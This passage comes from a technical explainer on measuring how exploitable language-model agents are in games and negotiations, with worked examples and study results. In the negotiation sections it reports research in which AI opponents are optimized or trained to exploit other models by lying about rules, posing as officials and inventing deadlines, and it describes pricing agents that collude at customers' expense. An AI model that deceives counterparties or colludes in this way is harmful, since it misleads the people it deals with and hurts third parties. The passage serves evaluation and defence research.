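Every model was clearly exploitable without the tool. With it, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the other four models remained exploitable for about 4% to 14%. Foster designed this analysis after reading the replies, so it would be worth repeating on new data.

### Working out one case

Suppose Row plays Top 96% of the time. Column's best response is to play Right every time, which earns 0.96 × 2u + 0.04 × u = 1.96u. In equilibrium Column earns 1.5u, so the gain is 0.46u, or 31%.

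At k = 8, Row would average 1.875u in equilibrium, but against a Column who always plays Right it gets only 0.96 × u + 0.04 × 2u = 1.04u. Row never gets the large payoff that attracted it to Top, because Column never plays Left.

Row's loss of 0.835u is larger than Column's gain of 0.46u, so this is not a zero-sum game. The two payoffs have a constant sum only at k = 2, which is also the only case where the opponent's gain equals exploitability in the usual sense. At k = 4 and k = 8, the percentages measure what an opponent could gain, which may be more or less than what the model loses.

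The averages also depend heavily on the prizes, and the same habits would have produced quite different figures with other prizes. As Column at k = 8, Gemini never played Left. An opponent who knew this would play Bottom every time and earn 2u, only 7% more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875u. Nemotron usually chose whichever action the prompt listed first. With a base prize of $100, it played Left about 91% of the time when Left came first, and an opponent who played Top would earn about 7.4u, almost four times the equilibrium payoff. This case alone accounts for roughly 24 of the 56 percentage points in Nemotron's average.

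### Why models work out the mix and then ignore it

When the models failed to randomize, they often still understood the game. Foster read 68 randomly selected replies in full. In every one from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action.

Both actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so the calculation gives a player no reason to randomize rather than pick one. The models broke the tie in other ways. When Haiku played Right as Column, its replies usually cited Right's larger probability in the equilibrium mix. When it played Left, they cited the two players' combined earnings. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one action, and it chose Top.

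This reasoning becomes expensive when the opponent can predict it, and anyone who can run the same model can do so.

Other replies relied on a guess about the opponent's move. In most of its sampled replies as Row, Qwen assumed that Column was equally likely to play Left or Right, which makes Top the better choice whenever k is above 2. Gemini's reasoning was inconsistent between the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that the large prize would draw Row to Top and played Right, but a Row player who expected Right would play Bottom.

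A separate task, with no opponent or prizes, tested whether the models could carry out a mix they were given. Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter the rest of the time. The task used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

Without the random-number tool, no model did this reliably. When the two probabilities were unequal, Qwen, Gemma, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter in every reply with reasoning on. Luna did not choose it in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did not in 46 of 3,840. When the probabilities were equal, Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time.

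When Qwen answered immediately, its choice came straight from sampling, and its choice frequencies missed the stated probabilities by an average of 9 percentage points. Reasoning doubled the average error to 18 points. In a keyword count, about two-thirds of Qwen's replies contained a statement that it could not generate a random outcome, which suggests one reason for the increase. Gemma's replies often described an imagined random draw, but Gemma then chose the more likely letter whenever the probabilities were unequal.

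The tool nearly eliminated this problem. All six models used it in almost every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

In the game, however, the model also had to decide whether randomizing was worthwhile. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where the two actions look equally attractive, but in only 7% at the higher prizes. As Row, it kept playing Top almost every time. Nemotron used the tool but chose the wrong mix, playing Left as Column in 31% of its decisions at k = 8, when the equilibrium probability is 12.5%.

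Raising the temperature is no substitute, because it pushes choices towards an even split, which is correct for Row but wrong for Column when k is above 2. When Gemma answered immediately as Column at k = 8, a higher temperature raised its share of Left from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%.

### Even totals and predictable sequences

A model can choose each action half of the time and still be easy to predict. Suppose that Row plays Top in half of all rounds but switches from its previous choice in 90% of them. If Column always expects a switch, it guesses correctly 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 2u + 0.1 × u = 1.9u, a gain of 27%. A tester who only counted how often Row played Top would miss this weakness.

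Models tend to switch between options too often when they can see their own past choices. In another version of the prescribed-probability task, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row and showed it a record of the earlier ones. When the stated probability was one half, seeing the record brought the choice rates of five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. These models achieved this by switching in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch half of the time.

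The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas only about 12 would by chance. An observer who had seen nine decisions could therefore predict the tenth. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. It appears to have treated the probability as a quota. The task had no opponent, so a model might behave differently if the prompt warned that someone was looking for patterns.

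To estimate the strategy of an agent that remembers earlier rounds, a tester needs the probability of each action after every possible history. With two players and two actions each, there are more than a million histories after ten rounds, too many to sample. But the tester can measure how much a simple rule wins against the agent, such as always expecting the agent to switch actions. If the tester chooses the rule using one set of matches and scores it on another, its average winnings are a lower bound on what the best opponent could win.

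### Choosing and scoring the reply on the same data

Estimating a model's strategy from a sample of its answers can make the model look more exploitable than it is, a bias that doesn't arise when the tester knows the true probabilities. Suppose a tester asks a model the same question ten times, finds the best reply to those ten answers, and reports what that reply would have earned against them. If the ideal strategy is to choose between two options with equal probability, even a model that does this perfectly will usually not split its answers five and five. The tester's reply then profits from an imbalance that is due to chance, so the model looks exploitable when it isn't.

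The usual correction is to split the sample. The tester picks the opponent's reply using one half of the answers and measures its payoff against the other half. The next table shows how the two procedures perform on average when the model plays Row and gives ten answers. All figures are Column's gain as a percentage of the equilibrium payoff:

| How often the model really plays Top | True gain from a best response | Reply chosen and scored on all ten answers | Reply chosen on five answers, scored on the other five |
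|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Only large weaknesses show up either way. A perfect mixer's false gain of 8.2% is as large as some real gains Foster found with the tool. This false gain falls to 4.2% with 40 answers and 0.8% with 1,000. The problem can be worse in a game with many decisions, because a best response can exploit chance imbalances at every information set.

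Splitting the sample instead makes the estimate too low on average. In the middle row, this happens because an opponent who has seen only five answers picks the wrong side about a third of the time. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, like the winnings of a trained opponent. It is also the amount an opponent could expect to gain after watching the model five times.

Foster used this method. The opponent learned from 20 answers per prompt for the public-weight models but only five for the commercial ones, so the commercial models' figures probably understate their weaknesses by more. With the tool, the estimates for Luna and Qwen are almost identical, at 3.7% and 3.9%, but only Qwen's is distinguishable from zero, because it is based on four times as many answers. Foster also calculated upper limits on what a fully informed opponent could gain with the tool available.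 These are 14% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna, so neither model has been shown to be safe.

Combining replies to different prompts can hide a weakness. At k = 2, the game is symmetric between the two actions, and Gemma as Row chose whichever one the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so Top made up exactly 50% of the combined replies, which is the equilibrium probability. Yet an opponent who knew the order would win every time and earn 2u instead of 1.5u, a gain of 33%.

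Whether to combine the prompts depends on what the opponent can find out. If the order is fixed, or the opponent can see it, the tester should measure each prompt separately and then average the gains, as Foster did. If the developer secretly shuffles the order before every decision, the tester should use the combined figure, and the shuffle itself makes Gemma unpredictable in this case.

### Moves that the model never made

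These calculations assume that the recorded moves are the model's own. In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun released a study of seven models that had played 1,855 games against one another. They later compared the results with the raw transcripts, found that many of the recorded moves had not come from the models, and published a correction.

The study had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models used up the limit before giving an answer, and the program that read the replies then filled in a standard move without reporting an error. Kimi K2 Thinking was the worst affected:

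| Game | Move recorded when the reply was unusable | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim (a bluffing game) | Claim 1, the lowest possible | 99.5% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half of the item's value | 88.8% |

The equilibrium bid in that auction happens to be half the item's value, so a model that had mostly failed to answer looked like an almost perfect bidder.

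The substitutions also distorted other models' results. Some models' ratings in the bluffing game rose by 43 to 176 points because they won easily against opponents whose moves came from the program. In the same game, the recorded rate of bluffing with low values fell to 34% by the last two rounds, which the first release reported as convergence on an equilibrium target of 34.0%. The rate among genuine replies was about 52%.

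The target bluffing rate was also wrong, because it came from a formula with different payoffs from those in the actual game. In Strategic Claim, each player receives a private value from 1 to 6 and claims that value or a higher one. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 points if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the actual game, they found an equilibrium in which players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with anything higher. In that equilibrium, the bluffing rate for values of 3 or less is two-thirds, about twice the original target.

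The new solution is an equilibrium in which a player with a 2 claims 3 half of the time and 4 the other half, and a player with a 3 always claims 3. A claim of 3 is therefore a bluff one time in three, and challenging it earns ⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 2 = 0 on average, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. The strategy behind the old target is exploitable for about 1.05 points a round, yet a model that matched it perfectly would have received the highest score.

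Discarding unusable replies can bias the estimate, because they may not be a random sample. When Foster first tested Qwen with reasoning, 285 of 3,024 replies hit the length limit, nearly all of them at k = 4 and k = 8. Discarding them would have removed the longest reasoning from the hardest cases, so Foster doubled the limit instead. But if a company's bidding system submits a standard bid whenever its model fails to answer in time, that bid is part of the agent. The tester should keep it in the data, since a competitor could learn to exploit it.

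### Games the model has not seen before

A model may recognize the test. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning in 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4 with a $100 base prize. A strategy that a model partly recalls from published research may not resemble its play in an unfamiliar auction.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games. The program varies the deck, the betting rounds, the chances to peek at cards and the scoring, and writes a rulebook for each game. In one game, players start with 10 chips and may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A player's score is the sum of their cards' ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. No model could have memorized the solution to a game like this, but it can still apply general knowledge of poker, and the researchers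 intended to measure that kind of transfer.

The benchmark's researchers solved 27 of its 50 games, so they could compare how models mix actions with how the equilibrium does. At decisions where the equilibrium mixes, they sent each model the same prompt ten times. No model mixed as the equilibrium does, which is consistent with the predictable play that GTO Wizard's researchers saw in hold'em. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model overall, changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. The test is less informative for the Google models because the benchmark's researchers had fixed the random seed for those models (the number that determines the sampling), so the ten answers repeated.

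Opponents could gain surprisingly little from this predictability. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a best response could win from the models' choices at these decisions if the models played perfectly everywhere else. It could win about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top group of models and 0.13 against the weakest.

These low figures contrast with the large gains in matching pennies, where the entire result depends on one choice that the opponent must not predict. In a betting game, many decisions have a single best action, and less may be at stake in the decisions that call for randomizing. The figures are evidence that failing to randomize can be nearly harmless, at least in games small enough to solve. They don't rule out large losses in a game such as no-limit hold'em, where an opponent can choose bets that exploit predictable responses.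 They also exclude any mistakes the models make at other decisions.

### The gap between beliefs and actions

A model does not always act on what it says it expects its opponent to do, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) show in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Inferring its strategy from that stated expectation can therefore give the wrong answer, though it would take much less work. They had three models with public weights (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The payoffs were random, and the models could see them and all earlier rounds.

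The researchers asked each language model to state the opponent's probabilities. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read an estimate from the language model's internal activations just before it acted. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs. In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play. Best responses to the stated beliefs would generally have earned more too.

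The 95% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts small gains as well as large ones. For example, a model that picks the better action 99% of the time still earns slightly less than one that always picks it. The size of the shortfall is more informative, and Llama's play captured only 34% of the difference in earnings between acting at random and playing the true best response. The result also held when Sobotka and colleagues considered only each model's most likely action.

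Part of the explanation is a preference for certain labels. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. The preference followed the letter A even when the order of the actions was swapped. Stating the beliefs in the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently raise the models' earnings.

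The gap is smaller in newer models but remains. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of games when Sobotka and colleagues added a third action.

A strategy can fall short of a best response without being exploitable. Uniformly random play in rock-paper-scissors, for example, can't be exploited, even though it isn't a best response to an opponent who favors one move. The prompt in these experiments included a warning that players might adapt, so some caution would have been reasonable. A consistent preference for the letter A is harder to justify, and an opponent who knew about it could exploit it.

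Shadarevian and colleagues provide evidence that strong models can act well on what they know about an opponent, at least when the information is complete. They had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with a full description of the program's strategy in the prompt. In five solved games, they scored the models' play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. With the description, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 0.98 and 1.02, where values above 1 are due to luck. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 with or without the description.

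## Negotiation and other games where both sides can gain

In buying, selling and bargaining, a deal can leave both sides better off. Exploitability has no agreed definition in such games, so testers must choose among several measures, which can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### What changes outside zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who maximizes her own winnings also does the agent as much harm as possible, and the game value is the best the agent could have done against her. In general-sum games, the opponent's most profitable strategy may not be the one that harms the agent most, and the game value no longer provides this benchmark.

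A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which each hunter earns 6 if both choose the stag and 2 if both choose the hare. If only one chooses the stag, that hunter earns 1 and the other earns 4. Both choosing the stag and both choosing the hare are equilibria. Each hunter earns 4 less in the hare equilibrium, but neither can gain by switching alone.

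The opponent's gain can also differ from the agent's loss. In the worked example from Foster's matching-pennies game, Row lost almost twice as much as Column gained.

The opponent who does an agent the most harm may also harm herself. For example, a seller who refuses every offer denies the buyer any gain but also makes no sale. A worst case that depends on such a seller is a poor guide to the risk from opponents who want to make money.

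### Dividing $100

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, for example $100. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Three hypothetical agents play the responder. The soft agent accepts any offer of at least $1, the fair agent requires at least $50, and the tough agent requires at least $90.

Suppose the agents also meet ten ordinary proposers who know nothing about them. Five offer $50, four offer $30 and one offers $90. The table compares the agents on six measures, assuming offers in whole dollars:

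| Measure | Soft agent | Fair agent | Tough agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from deviating, against a proposer who offers the agent's minimum | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Guaranteed minimum | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payoff against a self-interested best responder | $1 | $50 | $90 |
| Average payoff against the ten ordinary proposers | $46 | $34 | $9 |
| Average share of the money when there is a deal | 46% | 57% | 90% |
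| Rate of agreement | 100% | 60% | 10% |

The players' gains from deviating, which NashConv sums, don't distinguish the agents, because each agent is in equilibrium with a proposer who offers exactly the minimum that agent will accept. The soft agent can't gain by refusing $1, since it would then get nothing, and the proposer can't gain by offering more. The two are therefore in equilibrium even though the proposer keeps 99% of the money.

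The guaranteed minimum doesn't help here either, because a proposer who offers $0 leaves all three agents with nothing, and no responder can guarantee more than that. But this proposer gives up $99 to deny the soft agent its $1.

The third measure comes closest to the everyday meaning of exploitation. It assumes that the opponent knows the agent's strategy and cares only about her own payoff. In the notation used earlier, the agent's loss is

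L₁(σ₁) = r₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

where b₂(σ₁) is the reply that earns player 2 the most, and r₁ is a reference payoff that the tester chooses. In a zero-sum game, r₁ would be the game value. Here, every split from $1 to $100 for the responder is an equilibrium, so the tester has to pick one. With an even split as the reference, the soft agent loses $49, the fair agent loses nothing, and the tough agent gains $40.

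This measure favours the tough agent because it assumes the proposer knows that the agent will accept nothing less than $90. Ordinary proposers don't know this, and nine out of ten fail to reach a deal with the tough agent. The soft agent earns the most from ordinary proposers, since accepting any positive amount is always the best reply to a final offer. A tester who looked only at average earnings would therefore choose the soft agent, which an informed opponent can exploit most.

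The last two measures are misleading on their own, because the tough agent gets the largest share of the deals it makes and the soft agent makes the most deals. Combined with average earnings, these measures show whether an agent's problem is giving too much away or driving opponents off.

A self-interested opponent may also be indifferent between replies that give the agent very different payoffs. Suppose the opponent proposes how to split $100, and the agent always accepts $50 and accepts $25 two times in three. The proposer earns an average of $50 either way, since ⅔ × $75 = $50. The agent gets $50 from the first offer but only about $17 on average from the second. In a zero-sum game, all best responses give the agent the same payoff. In a general-sum game, the tester has to specify how to break ties, and a small error in the estimated acceptance rate can switch the agent's measured payoff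 between $50 and about $17.

Instructions can affect whether a language model accepts low offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that language models tend to reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximizers. A developer who tells an agent to maximize its payoff might therefore end up with one that accepts low offers.

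### Comparing negotiators with an equilibrium

One way to test negotiators is to use games simple enough to solve. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, uses auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. It compares the models' results with equilibrium predictions and tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave in to pressure and were vulnerable to anchoring, in which an extreme opening offer pulls the other side's expectations towards it. Many outcomes were inefficient, meaning that a different deal could have left at least one side better off without making the other worse off.

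The tests against adversarial opponents are more relevant to exploitability than the comparison with equilibrium is. In a typical public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, so two agents that both contribute depart from it, but both end up better off than if neither had. An agent that refuses a $1 offer in the ultimatum game loses a dollar, but a reputation for refusing low offers could bring it better ones.

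*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents as negotiators. The agents bargained with one another over a set of items that each side valued differently. The researchers estimated a meta-game from the results, found its equilibria, and measured each agent's regret, which is how much more the best available agent would have earned against the same equilibrium mix of opponents.

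In this analysis, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and struck the best balance between total welfare and fairness. A rigid rule-based strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Giving the models more strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

Regret depends on which equilibrium the tester uses. Suppose two agents each demand part of $100 at the same time. They get what they demanded if the total is no more than $100, and otherwise they get nothing. This table shows what each demand earns, with the regret in two of the game's equilibria:

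| Agent's demand | Opponent demands $10 | Opponent demands $50 | Opponent demands $90 | Regret if everyone demands $50 | Regret if 1 in 9 demand $10 and the rest $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $40 | $0 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $4.44 |
| $90 | $90 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $0 |

Demanding $50 is the only choice without regret in the first equilibrium, but the only choice with regret in the second. Agents earn $50 each in the first equilibrium and only $10 each in the second, where most pairs fail to agree.

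Regret also measures how much more the agent could have earned, which can differ from how much an opponent takes from it. The agent that demands $10 has no regret in the second equilibrium, even though most of its opponents leave with $90. Giving in is the best reply to an opponent who will never change their demand, but it becomes a weakness when opponents learn that the agent gives in and demand more as a result. A loss to the Tough strategy is therefore evidence of a problem only if the agent could have earned more by bargaining differently, or if it would also have given in to a bluff.

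A best-response graph shows several equilibria at once. It has an arrow from each agent to whichever agent does best against it. In the example, the arrow from $50 points back to $50, the arrow from $10 points to $90, and the arrow from $90 points to $10. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses such graphs to study pricing agents that adapt during a repeated game, including some based on language models.

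Another option is to measure the distance from a correlated equilibrium, a stricter version of the referee-based equilibrium behind deviation ratings. Hagan (2026) considers this the natural measure for negotiation. This approach doesn't assume that the players choose independently, but there are usually many correlated equilibria too.

### Opponents optimized for profit

A tester can avoid choosing an equilibrium by looking for an opponent that leaves the agent worse off than if it had walked away. The agent's shortfall is

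D₁(σ₁) = m₁ − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

where m₁ is the most that any strategy can guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, m₁ is the game value and D₁ is ordinary exploitability. In a negotiation where either side can refuse, m₁ is normally the value of no deal. Any opponent that pushes the agent below m₁ gives a lower bound on D₁, whatever the opponent's own motives are.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for such opponents using profit alone. They kept the target model fixed and changed only the opposing model's prompt. Their procedure works as follows:

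1. Start with a few prompts for the opponent and generate variations of each.
2. Play several games with each variation and calculate its average profit.
3. Keep the most profitable variations and repeat.

Nobody tells the opponent which tactics to use or judges its messages. In the main game, two players have ten turns to divide 100 units by exchanging messages and offers. Each player has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40 to share. A player who gets fewer than 30 units makes a loss, but would have broken even by refusing the deal.

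Before optimization, the opponent earned an average of 20 to 22, about half of the surplus. The next table shows how the search changed this. Each average comes from 20 games, and the last column gives the target's result after the researchers added protective rules to its prompt:

| Target | Opponent's profit before search | Opponent's profit after search | Target's profit after search | Target's profit with added rules |
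|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

All six models did worse on average than if they had refused every offer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted an average of 5 units when it needed 30 to break even. The largest loss in this game is 30, so the opponent inflicted most of the possible loss.

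Kimi-K2 lost much less than GPT-5.2, although ranking the targets by the opponent's profit makes GPT-5.2 look the most robust. GPT-5.2's rate of agreement seems to explain this. Each completed deal creates a surplus of 40, but the two averages for GPT-5.2 add up to only 26. If they come from the same 20 games, 13 games ended in a deal. In those deals, the opponent made about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. Refusing a third of the time reduced the opponent's average profit but did not improve the terms that GPT-5.2 accepted.

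The search also raised the opponent's profit in three other games. In an auction where the item was worth 30 to each bidder, some opponents earned more than 25, which means they won with bids below 5. In another game, two players each gain 70 if their combined contributions to a project reach 100, and otherwise get their money back. Some targets lost money by contributing more than 70, although they would have lost nothing if the project had failed.

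To write the protective rules, Wang, Politi and colleagues showed each target model its worst games, asked it to summarize its mistakes, and added the summary to its prompt. Every model then made a profit against the same opponent, but less than half of the 20 that an even split would give. As in the Go experiments, the researchers also optimized new opponents against the protected models. Most of the defences still worked, but some needed more rounds of attack and repair.

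### What free-form messages add

A negotiator who can write freely has far more possible actions than a poker player, who chooses from a short list of legal ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, though most are nonsense. Testers cannot try them all, so they cannot find an exact best response even when the underlying game is tiny.

Messages can also change what the agent believes about the game. The opponents in the study by Wang, Politi and colleagues mostly used urgency, invented constraints and false claims about procedure. Some misdescribed how the game calculated profits, while others posed as officials or claimed that the test rewarded quick agreement. These messages worked even though the target had been given the real rules. A test that checks only for known types of malicious prompt could miss many of them, since a false deadline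 reads like ordinary bargaining.

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that are free to send and commit nobody. An agent could protect its guaranteed minimum by ignoring all such messages, but it would lose any benefit from honest ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues designed a game called Trust-and-Split that shows how large this benefit can be (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

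In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round.

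If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for an average of 27.5. If they reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values it more, the average rises to 50. An agent that ignored messages would be harder to deceive but would give up much of this gain.

A tester can measure manipulation separately by training one opponent that may send messages and another that may only make offers. The difference between the agent's losses against the two opponents gives a rough estimate of how much harm the messages do.

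### A small model trained to exploit a larger one

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, rewarding the smaller model only for its own points. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their scores then widened. The result is an average over three training runs.

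The small model's exploit included lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one example the researchers examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider whether its opponent might be deceiving it.

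The same method worked against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though in only one training run. That run took about 56 hours on one H100 data-centre chip and cost about $300 in fees for the target model, far less than the $380,000 estimated earlier for a million hands of poker against GPT-5.4. The game is simpler, and a model that already understands language doesn't have to learn to write a persuasive message from scratch.

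Both targets used low reasoning effort, and a model that checked the rules before answering might not fall for the lie. The experiment shows that these two configurations were exploitable and that a tester could find the weakness without a more capable model.

### Agents trained to reciprocate

The exploiter in that experiment came from ordinary reinforcement learning. When Piche and colleagues trained models this way against copies of themselves, every model family they tried became greedy. To get agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, they used a method called Advantage Alignment, which gives each of the agent's moves a training weight of

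A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two players' advantages at time t, meaning how much better each does after the move than in comparable games. The constant β sets the strength of the second term, and γ gives more weight to recent moves. Ordinary training uses only the first term. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and the second term rewards moves that also help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and the second term rewards moves that hurt the opponent.

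The next table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents trained on the total score of both players, and the greedy ones trained on their own:

| Agent | Paired with its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

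The first row shows that an opponent can gain much less than the agent loses. A greedy agent earns only 0.7 points more against a cooperative agent than two cooperative agents earn against each other, but the cooperative agent loses 32.4 points.

A greedy player gains much less against an Advantage Alignment agent, because the agent punishes a player who takes too much and cooperates again once the player does. When Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against fixed agents of this kind, the exploiters learned to cooperate. In eight training runs, they did not gain the advantage the small model had gained over GPT-OSS-120B.

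Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, which they note is not straightforward to define in general-sum games. Their method was also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split agents ended up greedy, and all three runs broke down when the researchers tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B. The reciprocating agents also took some advantage of the cooperative agents, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

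### When retaliation makes cooperation safe

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move. Georgousis and colleagues used a 16-round version in which each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 6, and the other earns 1. The table shows how three strategies do in that game:

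| Strategy | Opponent's best response | Opponent earns | Strategy earns | Strategy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 96 | 16 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 66 | 61 | 31 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 32 | 32 | 32 |

No strategy can guarantee more than 32 points, so the shortfall is one point for tit-for-tat and 16 for always cooperating. Always defecting has no shortfall, which makes it the safest choice by this measure, but it earns about half as much as tit-for-tat against a self-interested best responder.

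This protection depends on the opponent expecting more rounds, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round. If both players know when the game ends, each has a reason to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Mistakes also lower scores. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and their average falls from 4 points a round to 3.5.

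In experiments by Georgousis and colleagues, most language models stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defected. They cooperated in about 10% of rounds and earned around 30 of the possible 32 points. Mistral Large did worse, earning as few as 18.6 points under one prompt. When paired with copies of themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round and earned 64 points. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often defected and earned between 31 and 49.

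The models that cooperated fully with their copies were therefore not unconditional cooperators, but they may still be vulnerable to an opponent that wins their trust and then betrays it. The study's algorithmic opponents followed simple rules. Its "tit-for-tat" opponent chose the best reply to the model's previous move, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always to defect, so it never rewarded cooperation. A stronger test would train an opponent to decide when to cooperate and when to betray.

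Retaliation also protects an agent less if that agent can learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to influence how other agents learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other competitive games, the trained agents steered their opponents towards exploitable equilibria. In cooperative games, the same approach improved results for both sides. An agent that updates itself after every negotiation might lose its habit of retaliating in this way, while an agent whose habit is fixed can't.

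Agents that meet only once can't retaliate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models one-off dilemmas based on high-stakes situations such as arms races. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that maximizes total welfare 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. The benchmark rates Claude's result as better, and everyone is better off if both sides cooperate. But a self-interested opponent who knew it was facing Claude would defect and leave Claude with the worst outcome. A welfare score doesn't show whether an agent always cooperates or does so only when it is safe.

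An agent also has to notice when someone has cheated it. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, but a real buyer may never find out that a seller lied. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* presents a simulated online market with this problem, in which sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers see only advertised claims and reputations.

Cooperation between two agents can also harm people outside the game. In the repeated pricing games of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high. A tester who counted only the sellers' profits would record a good outcome for both players and miss the harm to customers, who pay the higher prices.

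### Private values and what counts as a loss

To score a negotiation, a tester has to know what each outcome is worth to each side. Giving up three hats for one book is a good trade for an agent that values a book at 5 and a hat at 1, but a bad one if those values are reversed. Without assigned values, a tester can count how often the agent agreed but can't tell whether it should have. The tester also has to set a value for no deal, since an agent that sells an item for $40 is worse off only if keeping it was worth more than $40 to the agent.

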